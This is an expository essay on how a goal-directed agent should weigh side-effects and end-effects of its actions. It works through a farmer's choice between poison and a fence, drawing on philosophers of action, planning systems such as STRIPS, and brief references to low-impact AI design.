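# Side-Effects and End-Effects in a Goal-Directed Agent's Choice of Action

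## Aims, means, side-effects and end-effects

An agent is a being or system that can act. A goal-directed agent chooses an action because it wants some state of affairs and believes the action will produce it. The action will normally have other effects too, and so will the wanted state of affairs once it exists. Philosophers of action study what it is to act for a reason. Decision theorists study which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Both have asked how these further effects should influence the choice, and they have reached different answers, partly because they have not always had the same effects in mind.

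The *aim* is the state of affairs the agent acts to bring about. A *means* is an action or event that the agent expects to help achieve the aim. A *side-effect* is a consequence of the means that is neither the aim nor a step towards it. An *end-effect* is a further consequence of achieving the aim, and it occurs regardless of which means the agent uses.

### The farmer's field

A farmer wants to rid a grass field of rabbits and can lay poison, build a fence, or do nothing. Poison is cheap and quick, but it may harm the farmer's dog, which runs loose on the land. A fence costs more and takes more labour, but it doesn't endanger the dog. Whether the farmer uses poison or a fence, the rabbits' absence lets brambles spread into the field, because nothing now eats the young shoots along the hedge.

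Both complications are plausible. *Toxicity of sodium nitrite-based vertebrate pesticides for European starlings (Sturnus vulgaris)* reports that toxic baits can harm pets, livestock and wildlife; in Australian trials of a bait meant for feral pigs, one cow and four birds died from eating it. As for the brambles, something like the farmer's success happened across Britain in the mid-1950s, when the viral disease myxomatosis killed up to 99.9% of the rabbits in some populations. *The ecological effects of the decline in Rabbits* records that grass grew taller, woodland regenerated, and a few grasses or shrubs came to dominate land that had been rich in flowers. PTES's *The year of the rabbit* explains that rabbits keep the turf short, which stops shrubs and trees from establishing themselves. Better Planet Education's *Rabbits and humans* names bramble, gorse and hawthorn among the plants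 that would overgrow downland and cliff tops without rabbits. This evidence concerns open grassland and heath, so it would not apply to a ploughed field. But it fits the example in one respect, because the scrub came even though neither poison nor fencing had removed the rabbits.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A square represents the agent's decision, circles represent possible results, and a diamond represents how much the agent values the result. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. One arrow runs from the decision to the insurance money, and a separate one runs to the car.

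In the farmer's diagram, one arrow goes from the poison to "the field is free of rabbits" and another to "the dog comes to harm". If we ignore the fence's cost, a single arrow goes from it to "the field is free of rabbits". The last arrow goes from that aim to "brambles spread". If the farmer does nothing, the rabbits stay, the dog is safe and the brambles don't spread.

If the farmer uses the fence instead of the poison, the arrow to the dog disappears and everything else stays the same. Changing the means does not remove the brambles, because their arrow does not start at the means. They would come even if the rabbits vanished without anyone doing anything. So a bad side-effect gives the farmer a reason to look for another means, whereas a bad end-effect counts against the aim. If the brambles are bad enough, the farmer would do better to put up with the rabbits.

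If the poison and the fence are equally sure to clear the field, the brambles cannot help the farmer choose between them, because they follow from both. The brambles matter only to the choice between clearing the field and leaving it alone, while the danger to the dog matters to both choices. The farmer can cut the brambles back every autumn, but that is a further action with its own drawbacks, which the farmer would have to count against clearing the field.

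### Where the line between them runs

A side-effect can come after the aim is achieved, so timing does not distinguish side-effects from end-effects. Animals can be poisoned by eating other animals that have swallowed poison, so the dog may fall ill from a carcass in the ditch a week after the last rabbit died. This harm is still a side-effect because it depends on the rabbits having died of poison, and a fence would have left no such carcass.

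The same difficulty arises in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Low impact*, an essay on how to make an artificial agent do its task with few extra consequences. Suppose someone tells a machine to paint all cars pink. People will then notice that their cars are pink, which is harmless and part of the point. But if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, their further spread also comes after the cars have turned pink. Yudkowsky tentatively suggests distinguishing consequences of most ways of doing the task from consequences of only a few unusual ways, but doubts whether anyone can define "most" rigorously here. The farmer's case has a small version of this problem. Covering the field in concrete would get rid of both the rabbits and the brambles, so the brambles do not follow by *every* possible means. The sensible reading of "whatever means" is any of the options the agent is actually choosing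 between. The farmer is choosing between poison and a fence, and the brambles follow from both, so they are an end-effect.

Whether a consequence is a side-effect or an end-effect also depends on what the aim is. In *The Good of Man*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that an agent's ultimate end is whatever the agent gives as the last answer to the question "Why?". The farmer may want the rabbits gone "so that there is more grass for the sheep". The rabbit-free field is then only a means, and the brambles are a side-effect, because the farmer could avoid them by renting a second pasture instead. In the example as it stands, the farmer wants the field free of rabbits and has no further answer to give. With real agents, it is worth asking "Why?" again before concluding that an unwelcome consequence comes with the aim.

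"End-effect" has no settled use in the literature, and related terms draw the distinction differently. The closest is "follow-on effects", which Taylor et al. (2016), writing on the design of safe AI systems, use for roughly whatever is causally downstream of achieving the goal. In their example, a system builds a house for a homeless family. Stripping the neighbours' houses for materials would be a side effect, while the family's better prospects would be a follow-on effect, because they result from having somewhere to live. An end-effect can therefore be welcome. Taylor et al. also count the later collapse of a badly designed house as a follow-on effect, but under the definition above it is a side-effect, because a better design would have housed the family without it.

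*Desirism Book* (2016), a series of blog posts on moral philosophy, uses "unintended consequence" for anything that results from realising an end but is not itself desired, although in ordinary English the phrase suggests that the result was unforeseen. Von Wright has no separate word for such results. He uses "price" for the total of the unwanted things that follow from having got something and the unwanted things one must go through to get it.

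An older classification, from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, starts from the agent's state of mind. Bentham called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of it was a link in the chain of causes that moved the agent to act. It was "ultimately" intentional if it stood last in that chain, and "mediately" intentional if the agent wanted it only for what it would lead to. A consequence was "obliquely" intentional if the agent thought it likely but the prospect of it did not move them to act.

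Bentham's example was the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. If Tyrrel killed from hatred, the king's death was his aim. If he wanted to rob the body, it was a means. If he shot at a stag, knowing he was as likely to hit the king, the death was an oblique consequence, and if the danger never crossed his mind, it was unintentional. Bentham's categories match aim, means and foreseen side-effect fairly well, but none is reserved for end-effects. Harm to the dog and the spread of brambles would both be oblique, since neither prospect moves the farmer to act.

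### Belief, desire, intention and expected utility

What an agent can take into account depends on its beliefs, including beliefs about cause and effect. An agent can be more or less confident in a belief. The farmer may be nearly certain that the fence will keep rabbits out but much less certain that the dog would touch the bait. A probability, in the sense that matters for choice, expresses this confidence as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true).

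On one family of theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes likely to bring about the thing desired. People also want things they can do nothing about. Von Wright's example is sunshine on a chilly day, which one can want but cannot make an aim.

An *intention* is a commitment to bring something about, which guides later planning and action. Once the farmer intends to build the fence on Saturday, the farmer has to order wire and put off a trip to town. The American philosopher Donald Davidson at first held that an intention consists of a desire and a matching belief about how to satisfy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, many philosophers of action now reject that reduction because intentions play a distinct role in long-term planning and in guiding actions already under way.

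An agent can expect a consequence, even with certainty, without intending it. *Pro-attitudes*, a discussion of how to represent goals in logic, gives the example of a person who has the goal of going to the dentist but not the goal of suffering pain. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed exact tests for the difference. A simple one, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), is whether the agent could still achieve the desired effect without the other effect.

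*Expected utility* brings beliefs and desires together in one number. Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and need not be selfish. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

A bet on a fair coin that wins 10 units of utility on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so an agent who goes by expected utility will prefer it to an alternative worth 2. The formula does not specify how much to include in the description of an outcome. If the farmer describes the outcome of laying poison as "field clear" rather than "field clear, dog dead, brambles in three years", the calculation leaves out both complications.

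A *foreseen consequence* is one that the agent, when choosing, believes the action will or may have. Von Wright uses the phrase in much this sense and requires only belief, so an agent can "foresee" something that never happens. Whether a consequence is foreseen does not depend on its place in the diagram. A farmer who knows nothing about grazing will still get the brambles, as an unforeseen end-effect. The brambles cannot have influenced the decision, though they may give the farmer reason to regret it.

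### Rational choice and moral choice

Someone who says that the farmer "should" think of the dog may be making a claim about rationality or about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes between calling a choice rational because it fits the agent's other attitudes and calling it rational because the agent has reason to make it. Fit can be local or global. A smoker who most wants to be healthy, but who intends out of habit to have a cigarette and lights one, acts on his intention but against what he wants overall. A farmer who loves the dog more than the field but lays the poison anyway is in much the same position.

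What an agent has reason to do is more disputed. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin acts coherently in mixing it with tonic. But if reasons depend on the actual circumstances, that person has no reason to mix them, and an unforeseen consequence can count against an action that made sense to the agent. Desire-based theories derive reasons from what the agent wants, so they imply that a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war ought to intend to press the button that would start it. Value-based theories presumably avoid this implication because they derive reasons from what is worth wanting.

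Suppose the dog belongs to a neighbour, and the farmer cares about neither the animal nor the neighbour's feelings. Given the farmer's desires, the harm doesn't count against laying the poison, so laying it may be perfectly rational, though it may also be wrong. Showing that an agent is irrational to ignore a side-effect requires appealing to something the agent wants, but showing that it is immoral to do so doesn't.

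### Three questions and three views

People can disagree about the farmer's choice in three ways. They may disagree about which consequences matter, for instance whether the farmer should take the brambles into account or regard them as simply what a rabbit-free field is like. They may agree that the dog matters but disagree about how heavily to weigh a small risk to it against a clear field. Even if they agree on both points, they may disagree about how many consequences the farmer must look for before acting, since the brambles will have further effects and working those out takes time.

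There are three main competing views. On the first, only the aim and the means matter, so a farmer who wants the field clear and has an effective poison needs to consider nothing else. On the second, every foreseen consequence counts in proportion to its value and probability, so the farmer must weigh the dog and the brambles along with the field. On the third, side-effects count in the choice, but an agent who accepts one does not thereby aim at it. For example, a farmer who lays the poison knowing the risk has no reason to fetch the dog if it keeps away from the bait.

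## The view that only the aim and the means matter

On the narrowest of the three views, the farmer has finished deliberating after finding a feasible way to clear the field. Poison has other effects too, but on this view they belong in the reasoning only if they interfere with the aim. Few philosophers would defend the view in so bare a form. But much of what philosophers and computer scientists have written about reasoning from ends to means follows this pattern, and there are good reasons for reasoning that way.

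### Working back from the aim

The pattern comes from Aristotle, who thought that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves. Aune's *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning* quotes the passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that describes the procedure. The deliberator lays down an end and looks for ways of reaching it. If several would work, the deliberator prefers the one that reaches it "most easily and most finely". If only one would, the deliberator asks how to bring that means about, then how to bring about the means to it, and so on back to the first cause, which is the last step to be found and the first to be taken.

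*The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (Thomason, 2016) gives an example that the philosopher Anthony Kenny adapted from Aristotle. A doctor wants to heal a patient. Balanced humours would heal him, heat would balance his humours, and rubbing would heat him, so the doctor rubs him. The doctor's reasoning leaves out what else the rubbing might do, such as making the patient's skin sore, and what will follow once the patient is healthy.

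The words "most finely" allow the agent to consider more than the doctor's chain suggests. A farmer choosing between poison and a fence could reject the poison as the less fine means because of the dog. But the brambles follow from the end, which the farmer set before starting to deliberate, so Aristotle's procedure gives the farmer no reason to consider them unless the clear field is itself a means to something else.

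Von Wright made the link between end and means stricter. In *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, another chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*, a man walking to the station wants to be in time to meet a train and sees that he will be late unless he runs, so he must run. Von Wright called this a practical syllogism and held that it ends in the man's setting himself to run, which is more than an insight but less than a completed run. In *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972), the premises are that an agent intends *p* and thinks *p* impossible without doing *a*, and the conclusion is that the agent sets about doing *a*.

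An agent's dislike of the means can still lead him to drop the aim. Suppose the man finds running undignified and goes on walking. According to von Wright, he has altered his aims. He would still like to be on time, and would welcome it if a god carried him to the station, but he no longer wants to be on time as an end of his action. The syllogism does not specify how bad the drawbacks of the means must be for an agent to drop the aim. Von Wright also presented the later schema as a way of understanding and explaining behaviour, so someone can use it to explain why the farmer laid poison without recommending that he do so.

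Computer scientists turned the pattern into a search procedure. In planning, as Thomason describes it, an agent has a stock of actions, knows what each one requires and brings about, and looks for a sequence that leads from the current state to one in which the goal holds. STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, is the classic example. It describes the world as a collection of facts. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts that it adds and a list of facts that it deletes, and everything on neither list stays as it was. If we pretend that the bait is certain to harm the dog, the farmer's problem might look like this:

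- Start: *rabbits in field*, *bait in shed*, *dog well*
- Lay poison: requires *bait in shed*; adds *field clear*; deletes *rabbits in field*, *bait in shed*, *dog well*
- Goal: *field clear*

The one-step plan "lay poison" is valid because *field clear* holds in the resulting state. The planner's description of the action includes the harm to the dog, but that harm does not affect the plan's validity because the goal does not mention the dog. A planner can therefore represent a side-effect correctly without that effect changing whether the plan is valid. Whoever wrote the description left out the brambles, so the planner does not represent them at all.

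A deleted fact matters if a later step depends on it. If the farmer also needed the dog to bring in the sheep, the poison would spoil the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which someone needs both a loaf and a cake for a display. Baking a giant loaf is one way to get a loaf, but it uses up all the flour and so prevents the cake. The narrow view can account for such cases because they concern whether the agent will achieve the aim.

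### Reasons for stopping at the aim

Reasoning only about the aim and the means takes little effort. Thomason points out that even a moderately sized menu and wine list allows more than 400,000 combinations, which no diner compares one by one. A diner who wants a vegetarian meal for under twenty pounds can take the first that qualifies, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This saves more effort when consequences have further consequences. A farmer who tries to consider all of them has no obvious place to stop, but one who reasons back from the aim can stop on reaching something that can be done today.

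Success is also easy to define. Anyone can walk across the field and see whether there are rabbits in it. Checking whether the farmer brought about the best overall result requires knowing what would have happened otherwise and how much each part of the result was worth. Thomason doubts that this question always has an answer. A factory scheduler, for example, has to meet order dates, shorten the time that work spends in process, keep the machines in use and avoid disruption. Sales staff and production managers could agree that a particular order must leave on Friday, but they would weigh these goals differently, and it is not clear that anyone could combine them into a single coherent utility function.

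The defender's best point, I think a sceptic should concede, is that an agent can have more than one aim.

If the farmer adds *dog well* to the goal, "lay poison" is no longer a valid plan, and the planner has to look for another, such as the fence. This protects the dog more firmly than weighing its welfare against convenience would, because no amount of convenience can outweigh a requirement. Thomason describes a state highway official who wanted to join a firm that did business with the highway department. The law required a year's wait, so the official considered the salary and the risk of prosecution, then joined as an independent contractor. An engineering society's ethics board judged the conduct unethical. The official had not treated ethical prohibitions as overriding constraints, which would have ruled out the job however well it paid.

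Sergio Tenenbaum's recent theory of instrumental rationality, which Brunero (2023) discusses, has a related structure. The agent derives means from the ends it is pursuing, and principles of coherence also apply. Concern for the dog could enter such a theory as another end the farmer is pursuing.

### When the agent has another want

The main objection is that reasoning from an aim to a means is *defeasible*, meaning that a further premiss can overturn the conclusion without showing that any of the original premisses was false. "The farmer wants the field clear, and poison will clear it, so the farmer should lay poison" may look acceptable until we add that the poison would also kill the dog. The conclusion then no longer follows, even though both original premisses are still true.

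Kaneko (2024), in *Practical Syllogisms*, argues that inferring an action from a desire and a belief is invalid in symbolic logic. Aune gives the example of a miserly uncle. Someone is going to get some money, and robbing the uncle would get it, but it does not follow that the person is going to rob the uncle. Concluding that they will is affirming the consequent, like concluding that it is raining because the streets are wet and rain would make them wet. Aune thinks the information people have makes a choice reasonable or unreasonable, but that they do not normally deduce their choices from it.

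Von Wright's "unless" avoids the fallacy, but Thomason objects that premisses of that form will usually be implausible. There is surely more than one way to heat a patient, and reasoning about means characteristically involves choosing between ways. The farmer, too, could use a fence instead of poison. *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) also allows the inference when the means is the best one or is good enough. That is closer to how people reason, but a farmer who calls poison the best means must already have compared it with the fence, and may well have considered the dog in doing so.

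Kenny's own solution, in an article of 1966, was a separate logic for practical reasoning, the logic of satisfactoriness. Its rules are meant to preserve satisfactoriness as the rules of deduction preserve truth. Put simply, let *W* be a set of wants and *F* the relevant facts:

A plan is satisfactory for *W* if the plan and *F* together guarantee every want in *W*.

Laying poison is satisfactory if *W* contains only "the field is clear", but not if *W* also contains "the dog is unharmed", though the fence may be. In deduction, a conclusion that follows from a set of premisses still follows when more are added, but in Kenny's logic adding a want can remove a conclusion. The farmer can therefore change his mind without having made a mistake in either piece of reasoning.

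Peter Geach, replying to Kenny in the same year, welcomed this result. He recalled a letter to a political weekly in which the writer accepted a colonel's premisses and logic but rejected his conclusion because a premiss was missing. This objection is absurd when applied to reasoning about facts, because a valid argument stays valid whatever premisses are added, but it can be quite correct when applied to a plan, if the missing premiss is something that the colonel also has to want and that the plan would prevent.

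Thomason finds that Kenny's theory does not provide an account of validity that matches the reasoning. The farmer's case shows one difficulty. Covering the field in concrete would clear it and spare the dog, so it is satisfactory for both wants, and only a further want can rule it out.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare worked with a logic that runs in the opposite direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that in this "logic of satisfaction" one imperative follows from another if nobody could satisfy the first without satisfying the second. This suits necessary means, since if I am to make a cloak and cannot do so without cloth, then I am to get cloth. But if whoever gets drunk will have a hangover, the same rule leads from "let me get drunk" to "let me have a hangover", and people who intend to get drunk do not thereby intend the hangover. Hare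 could reply that an imperative need not express an intention, since someone who tells a friend to get drunk, knowing that a hangover will follow, is telling the friend to have one without intending it.

The hangover is an end-effect because it follows from being drunk, however one got drunk. By Hare's rule, "let the field be clear" similarly implies "let there be brambles". The rule treats the necessary consequences of the aim in the same way as the necessary means to it. So whether or not it is a good account of commands, a defender of the narrow view needs another reason to count only the means.

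Even if poison were the only way to clear the field, the farmer might still decide against it because of the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes someone who has reason to improve a college's policy but could do so only by killing an old don who vetoes every change. One response is that the need to kill him is itself a strong reason against improving the policy. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) argues more generally that inferences to necessary means are defeasible, because the agent adopts a plan, and a plan has to fit the agent's other ends. It should satisfy at least some important ones and conflict with as few as possible. Unlike Kenny's test, this allows a rational plan to sacrifice some desires, so the farmer has to decide which ones are important enough to keep.

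### Making side-effects part of the reasoning

Some philosophers have tried to repair the inference by adding the missing considerations to it. David Hitchcock's scheme begins with an intention to bring about a goal and has five premises: the means would directly help to bring about the goal, the agent can reach the goal, the means is permissible, no better means is available, and any bad side-effects of the means do not outweigh the good of reaching the goal. The conclusion is a decision to bring about the means. The agent repeats the procedure, as in Aristotle, until it reaches something it can do.

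For the farmer, poison passes the first two tests. Whether it passes the third depends partly on the law about baits. It probably fails the fourth, because the fence is available and spares the dog. If there were no fence, the fifth test would decide, by weighing the danger to the dog against the good of a clear field. The brambles come from the clear field, not the poison, so a farmer who asked only what else the poison does would miss them. They are most naturally counted as a deduction from the benefits.

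Hitchcock in effect abandons the narrow view with the fifth premiss. To judge whether one thing "outweighs" another, the farmer must compare their value, which reasoning from a fixed aim was supposed to make unnecessary. Hitchcock does allow an agent with limited resources to cut the reasoning short in some contexts.

Douglas Walton kept the simple inference that if an agent has a goal and an action is a means to it, the agent ought, practically speaking, to do the action. He dealt with the inference's weaknesses separately, by treating its conclusion as a presumption that stands until someone raises a critical question the agent cannot answer. These questions concern goals that might conflict with this one, alternative means, whether the action is possible, and whether it has side-effects the agent should take into account.

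This division of labour is sensible in a discussion. The farmer proposes poison, and a neighbour asks about the dog. The farmer need not prove in advance that nothing will go wrong, which would be impossible. But a farmer deliberating alone has nobody to ask about the dog, and may lay the bait without ever questioning the presumption in favour of poison. Hitchcock's version demands more of a solitary agent, who has to reach a view about side-effects before drawing the conclusion.

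### What happens when people neglect other consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton called this kind of neglect the "imperious immediacy of interest" and listed it, alongside ignorance and error, among the causes of unanticipated consequences. Someone may be so concerned with the immediate result of an action that they do not consider its further or other results. Merton found it ironic that a strong interest in a result gives an agent good reason to study the situation carefully, but also tends to bias or prevent that study.

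Merton's essay describes and illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how often it operates or how much harm it does. Neglected consequences can also be good. Aspirin, which people take for pain, also makes blood less likely to clot and can help prevent heart attacks. The essay therefore supports a limited criticism of the narrow view, that concentrating on the aim can stop people from noticing things they would have cared about.

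The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied the problem with computer simulations, which he described in *The Logic of Failure*. In one, he gave twelve participants almost unlimited power over Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa, and asked them to improve the inhabitants' lives. They had six opportunities over ten simulated years to gather information and make decisions. Many improved the food supply and medical care, and at first things went well. But the population then grew faster than the food supply, and famine usually followed.

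The famine resembles an end-effect more than a side-effect. The participants wanted people to be better fed and healthier, and their success made the population grow. A different way of improving health would probably have led to the same problem. They needed a further measure to deal with the growth, which required looking beyond the aim.

A larger study put 48 participants in charge of a simulated town, Lohhausen, for ten simulated years. The more successful mayors tended to consider how a decision would affect more parts of the town. They also asked more questions about causes and tested their assumptions more often, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of looking for side-effects. In both studies, the experimenters had also built a world in which everything was connected, so someone clearing rabbits from a small field may face fewer surprises. Even so, the Tanaland results are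 hard to dismiss as carelessness, since participants were asked to look after the whole region and still overlooked what their successes would lead to.

### Can constraints complete the aim?

A defender of the narrow view can say that all these people stated their aims badly. The farmer should have aimed for both a clear field and an unharmed dog, and Tanaland's rulers for a population that was healthy and would stay fed. As before, an agent can then stop once it has reasoned from the full list of aims to a plan.

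This works well for dangers that the agent already knows about, but people do not carry a list of everything they want to leave undisturbed. The farmer who remembers the dog may forget the neighbour's cat, or the owl that eats poisoned rabbits, and may realise how much the owl mattered only when it has gone. Adding a general clause, "and nothing else that I care about comes to harm", nominally completes the list, but the farmer then has to check every foreseeable consequence of a plan, and the reasoning is no longer quick. Engineers who design planners that minimise side-effects face a similar choice.

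Risk causes a different problem, which a longer list cannot solve. No plan guarantees that the dog will be unharmed, since even with the fence it might cut itself on the wire. Read strictly, the constraint rules out everything the farmer could do, and perhaps doing nothing too. The farmer could instead require that the chance of harm stay below some limit, such as one in a thousand. But a reasonable limit depends on how much the dog matters and how much the farmer would gain from a clear field, so the farmer has to weigh the two to set the constraint.

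The brambles are even harder to handle this way. If the farmer adds "no brambles" to the goal, neither poison nor the fence will achieve it, so the planner finds no plan. That is the right result if brambles are worse than rabbits. If they are only a nuisance, the farmer should drop the constraint, but then the planner ignores the brambles entirely. A constraint cannot represent the ordinary judgement that brambles are bad, but not bad enough to make the farmer keep the rabbits. It also cannot count a welcome consequence in a plan's favour, such as a fence also keeping out a neighbour's sheep.

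Some problems come with a complete list of relevant factors. The rules of chess define winning, so a player who sacrifices a queen to force checkmate overlooks nothing by ignoring the loss of the queen. Thomason calls the task of isolating and quantifying the factors relevant to a decision the "small worlds problem". Once someone has done that well, they may only need to reason from the aim to the means. In the farmer's case, someone first has to decide whether the dog, the owl and the brambles are relevant, and cannot do so by considering only the rabbits and the poison.

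## The view that every foreseen consequence counts

A farmer who weighs consequences, instead of imposing constraints, can treat the brambles as bad but still better than the rabbits. On the second of the three views, the clear field, the injured dog and the brambles are all consequences of laying poison, and each counts for as much as the farmer cares about it. The clear field may well count for most, since it is what got the farmer thinking about poison, but being the aim gives it no extra weight.

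### Wanted in itself and worth its price

Von Wright worked this out in *The Good of Man*, beginning with a test for what someone wants in itself. In the test, a person is offered a thing X that they do not have, and they ignore whatever they would have to do to get it and whatever would happen to them because they had it. If they would still rather take X than leave it, they want it in itself. If they would rather leave it, X is unwanted in itself, and if they have no preference, it is indifferent in itself. The answer holds only for that person at that time. Here von Wright departed from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, whose notion of intrinsic value he was adapting, because Moore did not think that such value varied from person to person.

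The farmer wants the clear field in itself. The brambles are unwanted in themselves, and so, probably, is a week of putting in fence posts. Von Wright held that an agent always wants an ultimate end in itself, whereas a means may be wanted, unwanted or indifferent.

Von Wright next brought the causes and consequences back in. He defined the *price* of an ultimate end as the sum of everything unwanted in itself that must happen before the agent can attain the end or that follows from attaining it. A shop customer pays before getting the thing, but this price also includes what comes afterward. For a farmer who buys wire and puts up a fence, it includes the brambles that come later. Von Wright knew that this was a wide use of the word and said that other definitions might suit other purposes.

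What von Wright calls the price of a good leaves out anything welcome that comes with it. If the fence also keeps out a neighbour's sheep, that does not lower the price of the clear field, though it is a reason to build the fence. Von Wright therefore asked which of two wholes the agent would rather have. The first, X+C, is X together with everything causally connected with its coming about, before or after, pleasant or unpleasant. The second, not-X+C′, is X's absence together with everything causally connected with that. If the agent prefers X+C, X is good for the agent, and if the agent also wants X in itself, X is worth its price. If the agent prefers not-X+C′, X is bad for the agent, however attractive it is considered alone.

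C′ is easy to forget. Going without X may require an unpleasant effort to prevent it, or may mean giving up something else that X would have brought. If the farmer leaves the rabbits alone, they go on eating the grass and may get into a neighbour's vegetables. Someone who lists only the drawbacks of poison is assuming that leaving the field as it is has none.

Because the comparison is between wholes, something can be good for a person who does not want it in itself, as a vaccination is for most people. Something a person wants in itself can also be bad for them. Von Wright described a man so fond of games that he plays all day, neglecting his education, his social duties and perhaps his health. Playing is part of his happiness, but it also causes his later unhappiness, which he would have to count among the consequences.

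In this scheme X is only what von Wright called the "nucleus" of the whole, the thing whose arrival the agent is considering. The agent's desire for X counts in favour of X+C, as does everything else in X+C that the agent welcomes. The comparison is also idealised. Von Wright was defining what is really good for someone, as opposed to what appears good, so he imagined an agent who knew all the causal connections. An agent who actually has to decide can include in C and C′ only the consequences it foresees.

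### From "good in so far as" to a decision

In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) and "Intending" (1978), Davidson considered in what sense an action is good if it would achieve something the agent wants. Suppose we express the farmer's desire for a clear field as the judgement that any action that clears the field is good. Poison would clear it, so laying poison is good. But the farmer also cares about the dog, so by the same method any action that harms the dog is bad, and if the poison will harm it, laying poison is bad. Both arguments are valid and their conclusions conflict, even though the farmer does not contradict himself by wanting both a clear field and a healthy dog.

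Davidson concluded that desires express prima facie judgements rather than judgements of that form. For example, laying poison is good in so far as it clears the field and bad in so far as it harms the dog. He compared these judgements with evidence about the weather. A falling barometer makes rain probable and a red sky at night makes it improbable, but someone who notices both signs should not conclude that it will rain and also that it won't.

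A judgement of this kind can stay true even when the agent decides against the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes someone who ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the flight costs more than the job pays. A merchant ship offers free passage. The person can choose the ship and still believe that flying is good in so far as it would get them to Alaska.

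But the farmer either lays the poison or does not, and cannot lay it only in so far as it clears the field. Davidson thought that to act, an agent needs an unconditional judgement that this action is better than the alternatives. He called this an *all-out* judgement and in the later paper, having abandoned his earlier view of intention, identified intention with it. The agent does not deduce the all-out judgement from the prima facie ones. Even "all things considered, the fence is better" relates a verdict to a body of reasons, and a person can accept it and lay the poison anyway. That person breaks what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires an agent to do what it judges best on the basis of all the relevant reasons it has.

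Von Wright's description of temptation fits this closely. Someone sees a good close at hand and wants it, ignoring what comes before and after, but shuns it when considering all its causes and consequences.

Davidson's account can include every foreseen consequence but does not specify how much weight the farmer should give each one. The German sociologist Max Weber had earlier made such weighing part of acting rationally. In *Economy and Society* (1922), an agent who acts in an instrumentally rational way weighs the means against the end, the end against the side-effects, and different possible ends against one another. "Instrumental rationality" now often has a narrower meaning, which is choosing efficient means to a given end. Weber contrasted his instrumentally rational agent with one who does what duty, honour or religion seems to demand, regardless of the consequences. A farmer who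 compares only the killing power of two baits would not satisfy Weber's definition, however thorough the comparison.

In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, Weber argued that a scientist can tell people about the foreseeable damage to other things they value if they attain an end, but that the person who acts must decide whether to accept it. A vet can estimate the chance that the dog will eat the bait, but has no special authority as a vet to say how much the dog should matter to the farmer.

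Even if reason can criticise only means and not ends, the narrow view does not follow, as Fehige (2001) shows in *Instrumentalism*. On his account, to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to take pleasure in the thought of it when one pictures it fully, and every desire counts according to its strength, whatever it is for. He sees nothing irrational in wanting to count blades of grass or own a saucer of mud, but he advises people with such desires to consider all their desires when deciding, which may include a strong one not to be stared at. For the farmer, the dog's safety therefore counts in the same way as the clear field.

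### Dewey on ends and what they cost

In von Wright's account, the agent first values X alone and then considers its causes and consequences. The American philosopher John Dewey objected to the first step, arguing in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people cannot sensibly value an end apart from what it takes to reach it and what it leads to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates the argument with a walker who is heading for a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance, so getting to the lake now looks less attractive. Then she sees a hungry-looking bear on the other side and decides she is better off where she is. The risk of falling is a side-effect of using the log, while the bear would be there however she crossed. Dewey thought both kinds of discovery rightly change how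 she values reaching the lake, and that it would be irrational to settle on that goal before making them.

One of Dewey's examples was Charles Lamb's comic tale about the origin of roast pork. A house with pigs in it burns down by accident. The owners touch the hot remains, put their scorched fingers in their mouths and like the taste. From then on they build houses, shut pigs inside and set fire to them. Dewey pointed out that if an end has its value apart from the means, there is nothing ridiculous in this, since the owners wanted roast pork and got it.

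The story is a good argument against deciding by the aim alone, but a less good argument that the pork has no value considered apart from the loss of the house. Von Wright could say that the owners want roast pork in itself, but have neglected to compare having the pork and losing a house with keeping the house and going without pork. This also explains why they would be delighted to learn of ovens, since there was nothing wrong with their liking for pork and an oven would let them have it without losing a house. The second view depends only on the weaker conclusion that an end's value by itself does not settle whether to pursue it.

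Dewey's theory also raises a worry about where value comes from. If we judge each thing by its consequences, and those by their own consequences, the judging seems never to end. Dewey conceded that it stops somewhere, at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear". The walker at the edge of the ditch does not ask whether being badly hurt would be bad. But she could ask that on another day, so for Dewey no end is permanently exempt from appraisal.

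Dewey had used a similar argument against the maxim that the end justifies the means in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). People usually object that the maxim excuses wicked means. Dewey replied that only results can justify a means, and that the mistake is to consider just one of them. Even if a lie would save a man's soul, it would also damage good faith between people, as lies usually do, and that counts too. He compared the one result considered to a finger held so close to the eye that it hides a mountain. He accused statesmen of reasoning this way about their country's welfare, and thought that everyone does so when they want something intensely enough. He also suspected that people avoid surveying the consequences because they half know that doing so would stop them. He offered no evidence for this suspicion, which is close to what Merton later called the imperious immediacy of interest.

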